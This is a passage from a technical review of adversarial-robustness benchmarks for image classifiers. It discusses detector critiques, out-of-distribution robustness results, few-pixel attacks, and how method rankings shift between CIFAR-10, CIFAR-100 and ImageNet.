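The last two attacks search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image, and the detector did little better than chance against them.

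Lorenz and colleagues also doubt that results on tiny images carry over to larger ones. On shrunken ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images at 32 pixels a side, 4.3% at 64 and 0.7% at 128. But RobustBench uses a limit of 4/255 for ImageNet, and at that limit the detector missed 17% of the 128-pixel images. At 2/255 it missed 41%, and AutoAttack still fooled the network almost every time.

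The larger problem with this critique is that its experiment used an ordinary network. An attacker can fool such a network with changes of 2/255, so conspicuous changes are unnecessary. Adversarial training forces the attacker to make larger changes, a benefit that RobustBench measures but this experiment doesn't. The attacks also didn't try to evade the detector.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a reason to doubt that such detectors would survive an attacker who knew about them. Suppose that a classifier with a detector is robust at 8/255, so that for every allowed change it either returns the correct label or rejects the image. Anyone could then build an ordinary classifier, without a detector, that is robust at 4/255:

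1. Run the original classifier on the image. If it doesn't reject the image, return its label.
2. If it does, search all images within 4/255 of this one for an image that it accepts, and return that label.

The search always succeeds, because the unaltered photograph is within 4/255 and the classifier accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the photograph, and within that distance the classifier never accepts a wrong label. The search would take far too long in practice, but nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by letting it run longer. Tramèr applied this argument to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that exists.

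The same argument applies to the Fourier detector. The network had 87% clean accuracy, and the detector's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of unaltered images. If the detector really stopped every attack at 8/255, it could be used to turn a network with ordinary training into a classifier with about 80% robust accuracy at 4/255. At the time, the best adversarially trained network without outside data had about 79%. It is much more likely that a determined attacker could get past the detector.

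Croce and colleagues defend a fixed, simple test because using the same attacks and the same limit on changes for every network at least makes clear which training methods work. They consider robustness to small changes necessary, since a network that fails against them also fails against any attacker who can make them, but not sufficient. They criticize an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for using excessively large changes, testing networks against threats they had not been trained for, and averaging results over attacks when only the worst one matters. They also state that a good score does not guarantee safety in the real world.

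### Attacks that a network did not train against

An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows changes that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 rules out. On the 0–255 pixel scale, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can move each by only 2.3 steps, but one who changes a single value can move it by 127. Training under the ℓ∞ limit includes no change larger than 8 steps.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 robust networks under conditions that differed from their training. For networks trained at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the six unseen attacks were:

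- ℓ∞ changes of up to 12/255
- ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5
- changes to the colors
- slight warping of the image
- two attacks limited by a measure of how similar images look to people

They also ran the usual 8/255 attack on photographs from four other collections with the same classes, and on photographs altered by 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. AutoAttack would have taken too long, so they used the faster minimum-margin attack of Gao and colleagues, which gives similar results.

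| Network | Usual test | Altered photographs | Unseen attacks | Rank, usual test | Rank, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
| Adaptive smoothing (two networks) | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 2 | 1 |
| Helper-based training, WRN-28-10 | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
| AWP with extra photographs, WRN-28-10 | 60.1% | 38.2% | 31.3% | 26 | 27 |
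| Hypersphere embedding, WRN-34-20 | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% | 76 | 99 |

Robust accuracy fell by 18 points on average under each kind of change. Li, Wang and colleagues stress that the best networks lose the most points and speak of diminishing returns, but the losses are similar in proportion. Averaged over both kinds of change, the WRN-70-16 keeps 57% of its robust accuracy and the TRADES network keeps 55%. The WRN-70-16's lead shrinks from 18 points to 11, so years of progress on the benchmark also improved robustness outside it.

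The benchmark score predicted robustness well for many of the altered photographs, but poorly for attacks with no ℓp limit, such as warping and recoloring. More data, augmentation and larger networks added little or no robustness beyond what that score predicted.

Individual networks can deviate far from the trend. Under Gaussian noise, the helper-based network's robust accuracy fell by 46 points, compared with an average of 9. Some networks trained with AutoAugment had a milder version of the same problem, which would not show up in a ranking of augmentation methods on clean CIFAR-10 photographs.

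Gradient masking may partly explain the high ranks of hypersphere embedding and adaptive smoothing. Both methods compute their logits in unusual ways, and the four attacks without an ℓp limit all rely on gradients, with no gradient-free attack like Square Attack as a check.

Common corruptions also matter when there is no attacker. The WRN-70-16's clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0% on the altered photographs. Croce and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks, especially those trained on ℓ2 changes, tend to be more accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images than an ordinary network. Their evidence for a link between robust accuracy and accuracy on altered photographs is narrower because it comes from 39 networks and three kinds of change, according to the OODRobustBench project page.

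### Changing 20 pixels

The sharpest drop comes from an attacker who can change only a few pixels but can give them any color. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested RobustBench networks on images with 20 changed pixels, about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image. The attack starts with 20 random pixels. At each of 10,000 steps, it swaps some for others, using the gradient to favor promising pixels and choose extreme colors for them. It keeps the swap only if this brings the network closer to a mistake.

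| Network | Trained against | Accuracy with 20 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 (Wang and colleagues) | ℓ∞ | 3.1% |
| WRN-28-10 (Cui and colleagues) | ℓ∞ | 3.4% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 (Gowal and colleagues) | ℓ∞ | 4.6% |
| XCiT-S12, a vision transformer | ℓ∞ | 8.5% |
| WRN-28-10 (Wang and colleagues) | ℓ2 | 7.5% |
| WRN-28-10 (Rebuffi and colleagues) | ℓ2 | 11.8% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Few-pixel changes | 34.8% |
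| PreAct ResNet-18 | Few-pixel changes, with TRADES | 58.0% |

The first network keeps 67.31% accuracy under AutoAttack but only about 3% under this few-pixel attack. The smaller network of Gowal and colleagues scores almost nine points lower under AutoAttack but does no worse against the few-pixel attack. The last two rows show that even a small network can withstand most few-pixel attacks if it trains on them. The paper doesn't give those networks' accuracy against ℓ∞ changes, so we don't know how this training affects it.

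Changing 20 of the roughly 50,000 pixels in each ImageNet photograph was enough to fool most networks in this test. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 17.2% accuracy. Training with ℓ∞ attacks hardly helped, since two versions trained that way kept 20.3% and 16.9%.

Croce and colleagues listed few-pixel attacks and combinations of threats as candidates for future leaderboards. *MultiRobustBench* has since introduced a leaderboard for several attacks at once, on the grounds that practical systems have to withstand many kinds of attack.

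### Rankings on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

RobustBench also ranks networks on CIFAR-100. The table compares five WRN-34-10 networks trained without extra images on both datasets, using the copies saved on 2 and 3 April 2026.

| Method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| OA-AT | 58.04% | 30.35% |
| DAJAT (augmentation) | 57.81% | 31.85% |
| Decoupled KL loss | 57.09% | 31.91% |
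| Low temperature distillation | 56.94% | 30.59% |
| AWP | 56.17% | 28.86% |

OA-AT drops from first to fourth, and AWP is last on both. DAJAT's lead over AWP grows from 1.6 to 3.0 points in robust accuracy and from 3.4 to 8.4 points in clean accuracy. Weight perturbation still helps with 100 classes. Adding AWP to LBGAT, the method that uses a guide network, raises its CIFAR-100 score from 29.33% to 31.20%.

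The advantage of synthetic images carries over from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 better than the ranking of the methods does. A WRN-28-10 trained with 50 million synthetic images has 38.77% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, over six points more than any WRN-34-10 on the page. Using the decoupled KL loss with the same architecture and number of images gives 39.18%. This 0.4-point lead is about the same as on CIFAR-10, which makes it a little less likely to be due to chance.

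Fewer networks can be compared on ImageNet, but the limited evidence suggests that the methods rank differently there than on CIFAR-10. Generated images gave far larger gains than the augmentation method AROID on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, AROID gained more than Gowal and colleagues did with generated images, though on a different network.
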